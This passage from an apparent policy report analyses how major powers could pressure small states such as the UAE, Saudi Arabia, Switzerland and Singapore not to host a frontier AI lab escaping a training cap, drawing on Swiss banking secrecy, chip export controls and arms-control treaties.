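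The United States was already investigating UBS, the largest Swiss bank, whose staff had helped Americans hide accounts. UBS was also close to collapse. In October 2008 the Swiss government put six billion francs into it, and the central bank agreed to take over up to $60 billion of its bad assets. On 18 February 2009 UBS admitted helping Americans evade tax and agreed to pay $780 million to avoid prosecution. The Swiss regulator ordered it to hand over the names of between 250 and 300 customers without waiting for the courts.

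The next day the United States sued for information on up to 52,000 accounts. In March Switzerland agreed to adopt the international standard for helping foreign tax authorities, a year after Merz's warning. In August the two governments settled for information on about 4,450 accounts. A Swiss court then ruled that the settlement lacked a proper legal basis, so the government turned it into a treaty, which Parliament approved in June 2010.

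The US Congress had meanwhile passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) in March 2010. It requires banks everywhere to report accounts held by Americans. If a bank refuses, American payers must withhold 30 per cent of certain payments to it, including interest and dividends. Switzerland signed an agreement in 2013 to apply the law, and it took effect in July 2014.

In August 2013 the US Justice Department offered Swiss banks that it wasn't yet investigating a programme for avoiding prosecution. A bank had to explain how it had hidden Americans' money and pay a penalty. This was 20 per cent of the undeclared money in accounts that existed on 1 August 2008, 30 per cent for accounts opened between then and the end of February 2009, and 50 per cent for later ones. The higher rates punished banks that had taken in customers fleeing UBS. Eighty banks settled between March 2015 and January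 2016 and paid more than $1.36 billion in total. Credit Suisse, which was already under investigation, had pleaded guilty in 2014 and paid $2.6 billion.

Other countries benefited later from a wider reform, the automatic exchange of information. Banks report foreigners' accounts to the local tax authority, which sends the data to the customer's home country every year. Switzerland's law took effect in January 2017, and the country sent its first data, on about two million accounts, in autumn 2018. Banking secrecy still protects people who live in Switzerland from the Swiss tax authorities.

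Full compliance therefore took about nine and a half years from the UBS settlement, but the United States received the first client names on the day of the settlement. Demanding the closure of one lab would be more like demanding those names than reforming a whole industry. But the wider UBS dispute lasted 16 months, until Parliament approved the treaty, and a similar delay could give a lab time to finish a large training run.

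### Dollars compared with chips

Washington could force Swiss banks to comply because they couldn't work without dollars. A large dollar payment between two foreigners usually passes through a bank in the United States. A Swiss bank without an American branch pays another bank, called a correspondent, to handle such payments. If prosecutors charge the Swiss bank, its correspondents may drop it to protect themselves, and its customers may leave long before a trial.

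Wegelin, the oldest Swiss bank, had no branches outside Switzerland and believed that American law couldn't reach it. It took on customers who were leaving UBS. In early 2012 US prosecutors charged it and seized $16 million from its correspondent account at UBS in Connecticut. Wegelin had sold most of its business days earlier. It pleaded guilty in January 2013, paid another $58 million and closed after 271 years.

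The Swiss government had much more reason to fight for UBS than it would have to fight for a single AI lab in Zurich. The bank's assets were worth more than three times the country's yearly output, so an American prosecution could have ruined the economy. A lab would never be that important to Switzerland.

Washington could apply pressure faster by cutting off dollars than by cutting off chips, because a bank needs to clear payments every day, while a data centre keeps running after chip deliveries stop. The lab would need a bank to pay its staff and suppliers. If Washington threatened to punish anyone who dealt with the lab, a Swiss bank that remembered Wegelin would probably close the lab's accounts immediately, without the Swiss government having to decide anything.

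### Where the money went

Some of the hidden money first moved within Switzerland, as Wegelin's new customers show, and some later went abroad. The economists Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman found that when a haven signed a tax treaty with a country after 2009, deposits there from that country fell by about 11 per cent. Much of the money seems to have gone to havens without such a treaty. They and Annette Alstadsæter later estimated that Switzerland's share of the world's offshore wealth fell from nearly half before the financial crisis to under a third by 2015. Hong Kong and Singapore grew, though partly because Asia had more rich people who wanted an account nearby.

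Not all Swiss banks gave up hidden accounts. In May 2025 a Credit Suisse company pleaded guilty to helping Americans hide more than $4 billion in at least 475 accounts, and agreed to pay $511 million. Part of the bank had kept doing this for years after the bank's first guilty plea.

Pressure on one banking haven partly helped its competitors at first. Moving money to another haven became less useful as more than a hundred jurisdictions eventually joined the automatic exchange of information. A lab that Switzerland expelled could also look for a new host, and it could copy its model weights there in hours. Its researchers would need new permits, and it could move any chips it had in Switzerland only if the government allowed it.

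## When pressure on a host fails

The United States was able to end Swiss banking secrecy because Swiss banks needed dollars and Washington needed little from Switzerland. A state hosting the departing lab could be in a stronger position if Washington depended on its help, if another country would sell it chips, if it already had all the chips the lab needed, or if it controlled something that American companies would hate to lose. No government has yet come under pressure over a frontier lab, so the evidence comes from current chip policy and from business deals made for other reasons, most of them in the Gulf.

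### When Washington needs the host

The UAE lobbied Washington not to start the war with Iran, but joined the American side after Iran attacked it. The UAE carried out dozens of air strikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* (reprinted from the *Wall Street Journal*). Emirati officials had been asking for easier access to chips since the Biden administration. Once the war began, they took the request directly to the White House and pointed out that India's trade privileges had improved after it became a Major Defense Partner in 2016. The July rule gave them most of what they wanted.

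A president who expected to need Emirati help again would be reluctant to cut off the UAE's chips over one lab. But the UAE also relies on American air defences, and this goodwill may not last. According to Just Security, the July decision could be vulnerable if relationships in the region shift or the leadership in Washington changes.

The UAE's promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States also gives Washington a reason to avoid a quarrel. The sum equals about 44 years of budget surpluses at the level the International Monetary Fund expected before the war, so most of the money would have to come from existing wealth or borrowing, if it comes at all. So far the pledge seems to have helped Washington more than Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department reportedly authorised chip sales in 2025 only after pressing the UAE to keep its investment promises.

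### The stake in World Liberty Financial

The president's family has also made money from the UAE. On 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, an Abu Dhabi company called Aryam Investment 1 agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Sheikh Tahnoon, who also chairs MGX, backed the purchase. Trump's financial disclosure for 2025 lists $263 million from the sale of the stake.

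MGX later used USD1, a digital token that World Liberty issues, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. It announced this in May 2025, shortly before the Trump administration announced its chip agreement with the UAE.

Critics infer that the money influenced the chip decisions. IANS's *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats alleged in June 2026 that the UAE had received a series of favourable decisions after investing. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the July rule "corrupt". In October a shareholder in Circle, another cryptocurrency company, sued, alleging that the two deals violated the constitutional limits on payments from foreign states to US officials. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reports that Circle says it had no part in the suit.

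World Liberty confirmed the sale but told ABC News that any link to the chip decisions was "100% false" and that Trump had no involvement in the transaction (*White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment*). The White House counsel said the president takes no part in business deals that would affect his constitutional duties. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that he hadn't discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or World Liberty's executives.

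The purchase, its timing and the payment to Trump are well established, but nobody has published evidence that they changed a chip decision. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, says the July rule contains no such evidence, though a regulation would be unlikely to include it.

The timing is weak evidence for the critics' account of the November 2025 approvals. Saudi Arabia's Humain got permission for as many chips as G42 that month, and G42 got far fewer than it had sought. The July 2026 rule fits the critics' account better because it favoured the UAE alone, but the UAE's role in the war could explain some or all of it.

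A conflict of interest could help a host even if it didn't permanently change American policy. A president who delayed punishment by six months could give a lab with 35,000 GB300s time to train a model the size of Grok 4.

Congress may make such delays harder. Democrats won the House of Representatives on 3 November, and the incoming chair of its Oversight Committee has promised to investigate the family's cryptocurrency deals (Gioino 2026, *‘Lawyer up’*). The Democrats can't override a presidential veto, but they can demand documents and testimony. Mohammed Soliman, the Gulf analyst, told EnterpriseAM he found it hard to imagine America completely reversing its cooperation with the Gulf on AI, even with a Democratic House.

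G42's exemption from chip licensing expires on 6 April 2027, and whether BIS extends it will be an early sign of Washington's resolve. If BIS extends it while G42 is still an Emirati company, Washington will have dropped its own condition to please a partner, which could give a departing lab some encouragement.

### When China can supply the chips

Huawei is the most likely alternative to Nvidia, and its output is growing quickly. It shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 there, although American rules keep its best chips out of the country.

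Very few Huawei AI chips go abroad. In September, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company couldn't meet demand even in China and had no plan for a full international expansion. It supplies limited volumes to a few countries he didn't name, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The first planned deployment of the chips outside China, which Malaysia announced in May 2025, involved only 3,000 chips.

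Each chip is also much slower than Nvidia's best. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, due at the end of 2026, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. A GB300 does about 5 × 10¹⁵, without counting zeros it can skip. So replacing 35,000 GB300s would take

35,000 × 5 = 175,000 Ascend 950DTs

That is 31 per cent of the chips Huawei shipped in China in half a year. Replacing the 350,000 GB300s in a gigawatt data centre would take 1.75 million Huawei chips, or about 18 months of shipments at that rate. China would have to leave many of its own companies short of chips to equip one foreign lab.

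The lab would also have to adapt its code to Huawei's software, and it would need more electricity because Huawei's systems do less work per watt. A Gulf state could probably supply the extra power more easily than Switzerland or Singapore. However, given BIS's warning about Ascend chips, a host that accepted them would risk losing its remaining American supplies.

Some evidence suggests that Huawei's chips are good enough for serious work. In September DeepSeek announced that it was replacing Nvidia chips with Ascends, according to ITPro's *Huawei is positioning itself as a viable alternative* (2026), though American controls had left it little choice. Huawei also plans to connect up to 15,488 of its next chips, the Ascend 960s, in a single system that would do 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. At 35 per cent of that speed, one system would pass 10²⁴ operations in about 26 hours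 and reach 5 × 10²⁶ in about a year and a half.

China therefore couldn't yet equip a foreign lab to stay at the frontier, but it could easily help one break a strict cap. An order of tens of thousands of Ascend chips for a Gulf data centre would be an important warning, especially while Chinese buyers were still waiting for theirs. Huawei would have little commercial reason to accept such an order, so Beijing would probably be behind it.

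Congress may slow Huawei down further. The Match Act, one of three chip bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, would restrict the chipmaking equipment that companies such as ASML in the Netherlands can sell to China. ASML would also need American permission to service restricted machines already there.

### When the chips are already installed

If the United States refused every new export licence, the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working. The host couldn't expand its data centres or buy faster chips, so the lab would fall behind over the next few years. During a single training run, the main difficulty would be chips breaking down.

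When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work about 200 times in 54 days. At the same rate, 35,000 GB300s would have about 1,500 such faults in the 189 days they need for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Even if every fault ruined a chip, the lab would lose only about 4 per cent of its chips. GB300s may be more or less reliable than H100s, but a host that ordered a few thousand spares would probably have enough.

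Other repairs could be harder. The racks need pumps, power supplies and network switches, some of which come from only a few suppliers. Nvidia could also withdraw its engineers and technical support. The host could store spare parts and hire experienced technicians, but it would have to do so before anyone suspected why.

Denying the lab software updates would hurt it slowly. The lab could finish a training run with the software it already had, since the chips don't need Nvidia's approval each time someone trains a model. But it would miss later fixes for security flaws, which would make its model weights easier to steal.

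Washington could also extend BIS's November rule on changes of use, and forbid anyone to run or service the chips for the lab. An American operator would almost certainly obey, and so would a repair company with American customers. An Emirati state company might ignore the order if its government had decided to protect the lab, because the United States cannot switch the chips off remotely under the present rules.

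The July rule has made it easier for the UAE to build up a stock of chips. Just Security points out that G42 no longer has to meet the security conditions in its earlier licences, and that the US government now has less information about what happens in Emirati data centres. A host that was preparing to resist pressure might buy many more chips than it had the electricity to run, or an unusual number of spares. A large order wouldn't by itself prove that the UAE was doing this, because G42 has an innocent reason to buy early: its exemption may end in April.

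### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills, would make the Commerce Department require some form of location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the last congressional leader whose approval the bills needed agreed to put them in the defence package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the bills will probably become law, but they hadn't by early December.

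One way to locate a chip is to have it answer signals from servers in known places. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 km away by cable. Replies to several servers narrow down the location. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining this method with physical inspections. It predicts a significant but manageable cost, and warns that location checks have serious shortcomings that policymakers have mostly overlooked.

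The industry has been divided over whether chip tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

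Nvidia has since taken some voluntary steps to track its chips. On 30 November it said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks which chips they have and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

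The bill may come too late for chips that a host already has. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by someone without legal training, quotes a version that a House committee passed in March. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce the requirement, which would apply to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so chips that stayed in the same data centre under the same owner would apparently escape it. Rehman also objects that the inspections need only be periodic, so a data centre could know when to expect them.

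Even perfect location checks would reveal little to Washington about the departing lab if the lab used chips in a data centre where the United States had allowed them. A signal can show that a chip is in Abu Dhabi, but not who is renting it or what they are training. Location checks would be more useful for finding a secret data centre or noticing that a ministry had moved its chips to a new site.

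### When the host has something to bargain with

Gulf funds own part of the companies that an agreement would restrict. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and helped lead Anthropic's February 2026 funding round alongside Singapore's GIC. EnterpriseAM lists Qatar's sovereign fund and companies linked to Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi conglomerate IHC among Anthropic's other known investors. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't show how much they own, because none has reached the 5 per cent stake that requires disclosure.

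Investors expect Anthropic to be worth $1.5–1.75 trillion, so a stake of just under 5 per cent would be worth $75–88 billion. The funds' real holdings are probably much smaller. In any case, a minority investor can't normally stop an American company from obeying American law, and the US government could freeze the shares. The funds would have more influence over a lab that urgently needed new money, since they could refuse to invest again.

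The UAE government could make a more direct threat, to cut off power to American data centres in the country or seize their chips. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* considered this possibility in 2025, along with a freeze on Gulf investment in the United States and a return to Chinese suppliers. OpenAI, Oracle and their partners would lobby hard to protect Stargate UAE.

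But the UAE could carry out this threat only once, because few foreign companies would build there again and Washington would stop sending chips. American companies might also cope with the loss better than the UAE hopes. Iranian attacks knocked out Amazon's servers in the UAE and Bahrain in early March, and they were still offline in July. This doesn't seem to have made the United States more willing to give in to Iran.

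The American companies would also have little reason to defend the departing lab. They would have to obey the cap while the lab trained a better model nearby, so they would want Washington to protect their own data centres and shut the lab down. The United States could make this easier by punishing only the lab's landlord and keeping the American tenants' exemptions. If the landlord was G42, which is also building Stargate UAE, it would be harder to punish the landlord without harming the American tenants.

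Saudi Arabia has less leverage over the United States. Humain has its own deal with xAI, but few American data centres are running there, and the United States can still revoke Humain's licence for a particular product or customer.

The UAE's bargaining position would improve if American labs moved their main training runs there, instead of only using data centres in the country to serve customers. Losing a data centre that serves customers is expensive, but a lab that lost its main training site could fall months behind. Outsiders should be able to see a move on that scale in the companies' leases and power contracts. Once a lab is publicly traded, they could also see any Gulf stake above 5 per cent in its regulatory filings.

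### When the United States and China disagree

All these weaknesses matter more if one of the two largest powers protects the host. No example involves an AI lab, but North Korea shows how quickly a powerful country can stop supporting enforcement. Russia and China voted for United Nations sanctions on North Korea's nuclear programme from 2006 to 2017. In March 2024, when Russia was using North Korean shells in Ukraine, it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions. The sanctions remained in force, but the panel had to close. North Korea is poor and was already isolated, so a rich trading state would have much more to lose by relying on one protector.

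China might protect a host if it suspected the United States of cheating on the agreement, or if the lab offered it access to the model. It could buy the host's exports, lend it money and send it some Huawei chips. In the earlier example, where the host risked losing $40 billion, China could raise the break-even chance of punishment from 7.5 to 15 per cent a year by covering half the loss.

| | Both powers enforce the agreement | China protects the host | The United States protects the host |
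|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Smuggled ones only | Huawei's, in limited numbers | Nvidia's |
| Payments in dollars | Blocked | Blocked | Available |
| Customers in the two countries | Almost none | Some in China | Many in the United States |
| Probable result for the lab | One or two training runs, then decline | Breaks a low cap but falls behind the frontier | Stays near the frontier |

These outcomes are guesses based on current chip supplies, and China's position would improve as Huawei produced more chips. Chinese officials might also ask for a lot in return, such as the model weights of a lab that had left California to escape government control.

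American protection would be much more valuable because the United States controls most of what the lab needs. The United States might delay action against the host rather than openly promise to protect it. BIS could keep approving chips for the host while officials told Beijing they were still investigating. China could buy less oil from the UAE, but it couldn't stop Nvidia's deliveries. Its most effective response would probably be to leave the agreement and let Chinese companies train above the cap as well.

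If both the United States and China enforced the agreement, the host couldn't turn to Huawei for chips or play one power against the other. It could still use chips it had already installed, so the two powers would have to act within the few months a training run takes. They would also have to agree on the facts quickly. If Washington blacklisted the lab's landlord and Beijing hadn't done the same within a few weeks, the host would have good reason to think Beijing might protect it.

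## Terms that could bring small states into an agreement

The major powers could punish a state for hosting the departing lab, but they would have to agree quickly and keep up the pressure. They might find it easier to bring the state into the agreement before any lab asked it for help. Evidence on how to do this comes from proposals that no government has adopted and from older treaties on ozone, chemical weapons and nuclear power.

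### Whether everyone has to join

Critics of a halt to frontier training object that a single state outside the agreement could defeat it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) accepts this and adds that a non-party does harm even if it never trains a dangerous model. Members have to pay to monitor it. Its companies avoid the cost of complying with the rules and can undercut companies elsewhere, which then press their own governments not to join. A member could also secretly move research there, and even a few emigrating researchers would matter because few people can advance the frontier.

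MIRI replies that a coalition doesn't need every country if it controls the chips, the factories and access to cloud computing. American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the processors, and ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, no outsider could make competitive chips. The chips that countries outside the agreement already had would wear out, and inspectors would monitor any chips those countries rented from members.

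This works best against a state with few chips when the agreement starts. G42 has approval to buy chips equivalent to about 88,000 H100s, which could exceed MIRI's limit within hours. MIRI accepts that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips must join, and expects their dependence on American and Chinese trade to persuade them. Under a strict cap, then, the coalition would probably need the UAE to join, though it could do without most other countries.

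### How the MIRI draft treats non-parties

Article VI of the November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets a presumption against selling AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-parties. Sales of other advanced chips, defined as those made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, would need approval from the agreement's technical body. That definition includes the processors in modern phones, so a state outside the agreement might have trouble importing many products besides AI hardware.

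Members could keep their chips, but under supervision. They would have 120 days to move every cluster bigger than 16 H100s into declared facilities that inspectors could visit. Non-parties could still rent these chips for permitted work, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could later ban such rentals.

Under Article VIII, members must not fund, host, teach or equip prohibited research, and MIRI wants this ban to apply to their citizens and companies abroad. An engineer who moved to Abu Dhabi with the departing lab could therefore face arrest. MIRI would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for the lab to hire.

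Article X encourages members to look for dangerous AI work in non-parties but doesn't require them to. Only members must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, so to monitor non-parties, members would have to rely on satellites, spies and whistleblowers, who could claim asylum.

If these measures failed, Article XII would let any member act on credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. Members would normally start with sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb the data centre, or seize its chips. Article II presumes that any unauthorised training above the limit is aimed at building superintelligence, even if the departing lab denies it.

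Members would not all have to take part in measures against non-parties. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft notes that Article I requires them only to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures. This makes it easier for a neutral state to join, though Switzerland might still decline, since it closed its airspace to American military flights for the Iraq war in 2003.

The draft agreement threatens small states with much more than it offers them. Members get a presumption in favour of their chip purchases, and Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure as further inducements. But small states don't get a vote. The Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, which can amend the agreement for all members if they both agree. A member that disliked an amendment would have to give 12 months' notice to leave, and hand over or disable its large chip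 clusters in that time. A government with a gigawatt of chips would therefore have to trust the United States and China a great deal to join.

### When only one power wants to enforce it

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other state. This is plausible while the two countries want the same thing, but less so if, for example, the United States needs the UAE's help against Iran and would rather leave the departing lab alone.

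The draft would take away one of Washington's easiest ways to bring small states into an agreement. Today BIS can approve chip sales to the UAE without foreign approval. Under Article VI, the technical body would have to authorise the sale, and China could veto its decision. If the United States shipped the chips anyway, it would openly break the agreement.

For most other measures, a disagreement would favour the host, because the Council acts only by consensus. The United States could block a joint demand for an inspection, or a finding that it had itself helped the lab. China could still take protective action alone, because the Council reviews such action only afterwards, but sabotaging a data centre next to an American air base would be extremely dangerous.

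Drafters could reverse the voting rule so that penalties began automatically once the technical body confirmed a violation and stopped only if both powers agreed. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar mechanism. Any one of the main participants could restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and a permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism to restore sanctions in September 2025. Russia and China objected but could not veto the sanctions, so they refused to recognise them. The two powers would also be reluctant to let a technical body commit them to a quarrel with an ally.

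### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that relies on trade restrictions instead of military threats. An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies, if their laws met minimum standards and their regulators could enforce them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to those countries.

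National regulators would deal with the companies, so governments wouldn't have to show foreign inspectors their labs' secrets. A country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.

A country's certification could also depend on whether it enforces the rules against others. If Switzerland kept buying AI services from an uncertified UAE, it could lose its own certificate. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual problem with sanctions, because countries would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules. This condition would make a single protector less useful to a host, unless the protector was too important for others to decertify.

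Aviation already works partly like this. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country doesn't meet international safety standards, it can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States. Trager and colleagues also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Listing carries no automatic penalty, but banks check payments from listed countries more closely. The task force listed the UAE in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after the country had increased its fines and prosecutions. So this kind of pressure has worked on one of the four possible hosts, although two years would be too slow to stop a training run.

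The proposal covers only civilian AI, so it excludes systems built under direct state authority for military or intelligence purposes. The UAE could put the lab under its defence ministry and claim the rules no longer applied. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether an engineer had used a banned model to design an imported pump. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warns that countries tend to set international standards slowly, while AI changes quickly and unpredictably.

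The main attraction for a small rich state is that every state would face the same test. Trager and colleagues also want states without frontier labs to sit on the organisation's board. They suggest a smaller group of states could start and admit others later.

### A coalition without the superpowers

Another proposal starts with the middle powers, countries with some wealth and influence but no leading lab. They would sign an agreement that took effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. The EU and India together would just about meet both conditions. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Switzerland together have less than 3 per cent of world GDP and less than 1 per cent of world population, so the agreement could take effect without them.

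Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of AI services from them. The penalties would become harsher as an outsider's research became more dangerous, up to complete economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty together, so that the target couldn't retaliate against a single member. The proposal's supporters hope the coalition would eventually grow large enough for the superpowers to join too.

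The United States could offer one member of the coalition a better deal, or threaten it, until it left. Defenders of the plan suggest heavy penalties for leaving, but concede that it could work only if governments were seriously worried about superintelligence. The coalition would have some leverage over chips because ASML is Dutch, but less over Nvidia.

Forethought, a research organisation, recommends that middle powers such as Japan and the United Kingdom help the United States to beat China, and use America's need for their help to protect their own position. The UAE has done something similar by giving up Huawei equipment.

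Both strategies give small states the most influence before the United States and China reach a deal, because afterward the United States has less reason to offer much in return for help against China. A small state that wants good terms should therefore negotiate early, and a middle-power coalition could help it do so. If Switzerland and Singapore had already accepted a cap through such a coalition, the departing lab would have two fewer possible hosts.

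### Ozone and chemical weapons

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in fridges and spray cans. Under Article 4, members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members by 1990, and a later amendment banned exports to non-members from 1993. Members also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as fridges and car air conditioners. They considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, but decided in 1993 that this wasn't practical. A ban on goods made with the help of AI would be at least as hard to apply.

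China and India initially stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, partly because the replacement chemicals cost more. In 1990 members agreed to set up a fund under Article 10 to cover poorer countries' extra costs. The fund started with $160 million for three years, and richer members promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion. Developing countries also got an extra ten years to meet the original limits.

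Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it originally covered. The protocol's trade limits probably helped, because they left CFC producers little to gain by staying outside. But companies could also make money from substitutes for CFCs, while a departing lab's customers might not find a substitute for a model above the cap.

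The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Members may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals, such as nerve agents, only to other members and only for a few purposes, such as medical research. Since April 2000, the convention has also banned members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals, which have some commercial uses, with non-members. Schedule 3 chemicals have large industrial uses, so members can still export them to a non-member that certifies it will use them peacefully. An AI agreement could similarly distinguish between chips for training, chips for running existing models and ordinary processors.

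The threat to trade influenced rich countries as well as poor ones. American chemical companies lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention, warning that they could lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in exports, and the Senate did so five days before the treaty took effect. The convention now has 193 parties, which had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. For at least the first three, security seems to matter more than access to chemicals. Membership didn't guarantee compliance either. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American attack and then used chemical weapons again.

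The four possible hosts joined both treaties, as well as the older Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

| State | Joined the NPT (in force 1970) | Joined the Montreal Protocol (in force 1989) | Joined the Chemical Weapons Convention (in force 1997) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 1995 | 1989 | 2000 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1988 | 1993 | 1996 |
| Singapore | 1976 | 1989 | 1997 |
| Switzerland | 1977 | 1988 | 1995 |

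The four states took between 6 and 25 years to join the NPT after it took effect, but no more than about four to join the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The NPT has weaker trade rules, since it lets members sell nuclear material to non-parties that accept inspections on it. Saudi Arabia joined the Montreal Protocol two months after the ban on exports to non-parties began, and the UAE joined the Chemical Weapons Convention seven months after its ban on Schedule 2 trade with non-parties. Four states are too few to show that trade limits made the difference, and by the 1990s governments were signing more treaties of every kind. Even a four-year delay would be far too long for an AI agreement, because a lab outside it could undermine it within months.

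### The UAE's nuclear bargain

The UAE once helped spread nuclear technology, mostly by failing to check what passed through its ports. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, sold equipment and designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea from the 1980s onwards. Enrichment increases the share of uranium atoms that split easily, which can produce reactor fuel or, if taken much further, material for a bomb.

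Khan's network used Dubai as its trading base. The city had busy free zones and few inspections, and the UAE had no export-control law. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, ran a computer company there that served as a front. According to a Malaysian police report, he arranged to send two containers of used centrifuge parts from Dubai to Iran in the mid-1990s for about $3 million. In October 2003 American and British intelligence tracked a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya, and its owner diverted it to Italy. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

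The UAE took three more years to pass a law. In February 2007 BIS proposed stricter licensing for a new group of countries through which sensitive goods often reached other destinations. It didn't name any, but the UAE was widely expected to be one of them. That August the UAE adopted its first general export-control law, which allowed it to restrict imports, exports and goods in transit on security grounds. BIS never created the new group. The timing suggests that the threat of stricter licensing worked, although the UAE was slower to apply the law than to pass it.

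The UAE's government also wanted nuclear power, because demand for electricity was growing quickly. In April 2008 it published a policy that ruled out enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, which can yield plutonium for weapons. American law requires a cooperation agreement, known as a 123 agreement, before companies can export reactors and their main parts. The Bush administration signed one with the UAE in January 2009. The Obama administration then renegotiated it to make the promise on enrichment legally binding, and signed the new version in May. If the UAE breaks the promise, the United States can end its cooperation. The UAE also accepted stricter international inspections.

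The agreement took effect on 17 December 2009. Ten days later the UAE ordered four reactors from a South Korean group for about $20 billion. The design used American technology, so the order depended on good relations with Washington. The first reactor started supplying power in 2020 and the last began commercial operation in 2024. The four reactors produce about a quarter of the country's electricity.

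In 2009 the UAE promised the United States that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, in return for help with nuclear power. It had no enrichment or reprocessing industry to give up, and the promise helped repair its reputation, which A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network had damaged by operating through Dubai. A promise to turn away frontier AI labs would be similar, since none is based there now. But the UAE lost little by not making its own reactor fuel, because it could buy fuel from several countries. There would be far fewer sellers of access to frontier models, and the governments behind the agreement would control nearly all of them, so the UAE would probably want stronger guarantees than it got in 2009.

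The nuclear bargain also took 20 months from the policy paper to the final agreement. If the major powers started similar talks on the day they announced the cap, the departing lab could be training in Abu Dhabi before the talks ended.

### Saudi Arabia's claim to enrichment

Saudi Arabia has long refused to make the same promise. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that the kingdom would develop a nuclear bomb as soon as possible if Iran did. In January 2025 its energy minister said the country would enrich and sell uranium.

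American governments spent years trying to get Saudi Arabia to accept the UAE's terms. In November 2025 the United States and Saudi Arabia announced that they had finished negotiating their own agreement on civil nuclear power. News agencies reported in February 2026 that a document the Trump administration had sent to Congress left open the possibility of uranium enrichment in Saudi Arabia. It also suggested that the kingdom might not have to accept the stricter international inspections that the UAE allows. Saudi Arabia doesn't appear to have given up its claim since then.

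Saudi Arabia may therefore get better terms by holding out than the UAE got by agreeing early. The UAE's agreement lets it ask to renegotiate if the United States gives a more favourable deal to another Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons.

The same rivalry could affect an AI agreement. BIS already gives the UAE better access to chips than Saudi Arabia, and Saudi Arabia might be more willing to host the lab if the agreement made this gap permanent. If the UAE thought Saudi Arabia would get an exemption from the cap, it would ask for one too.

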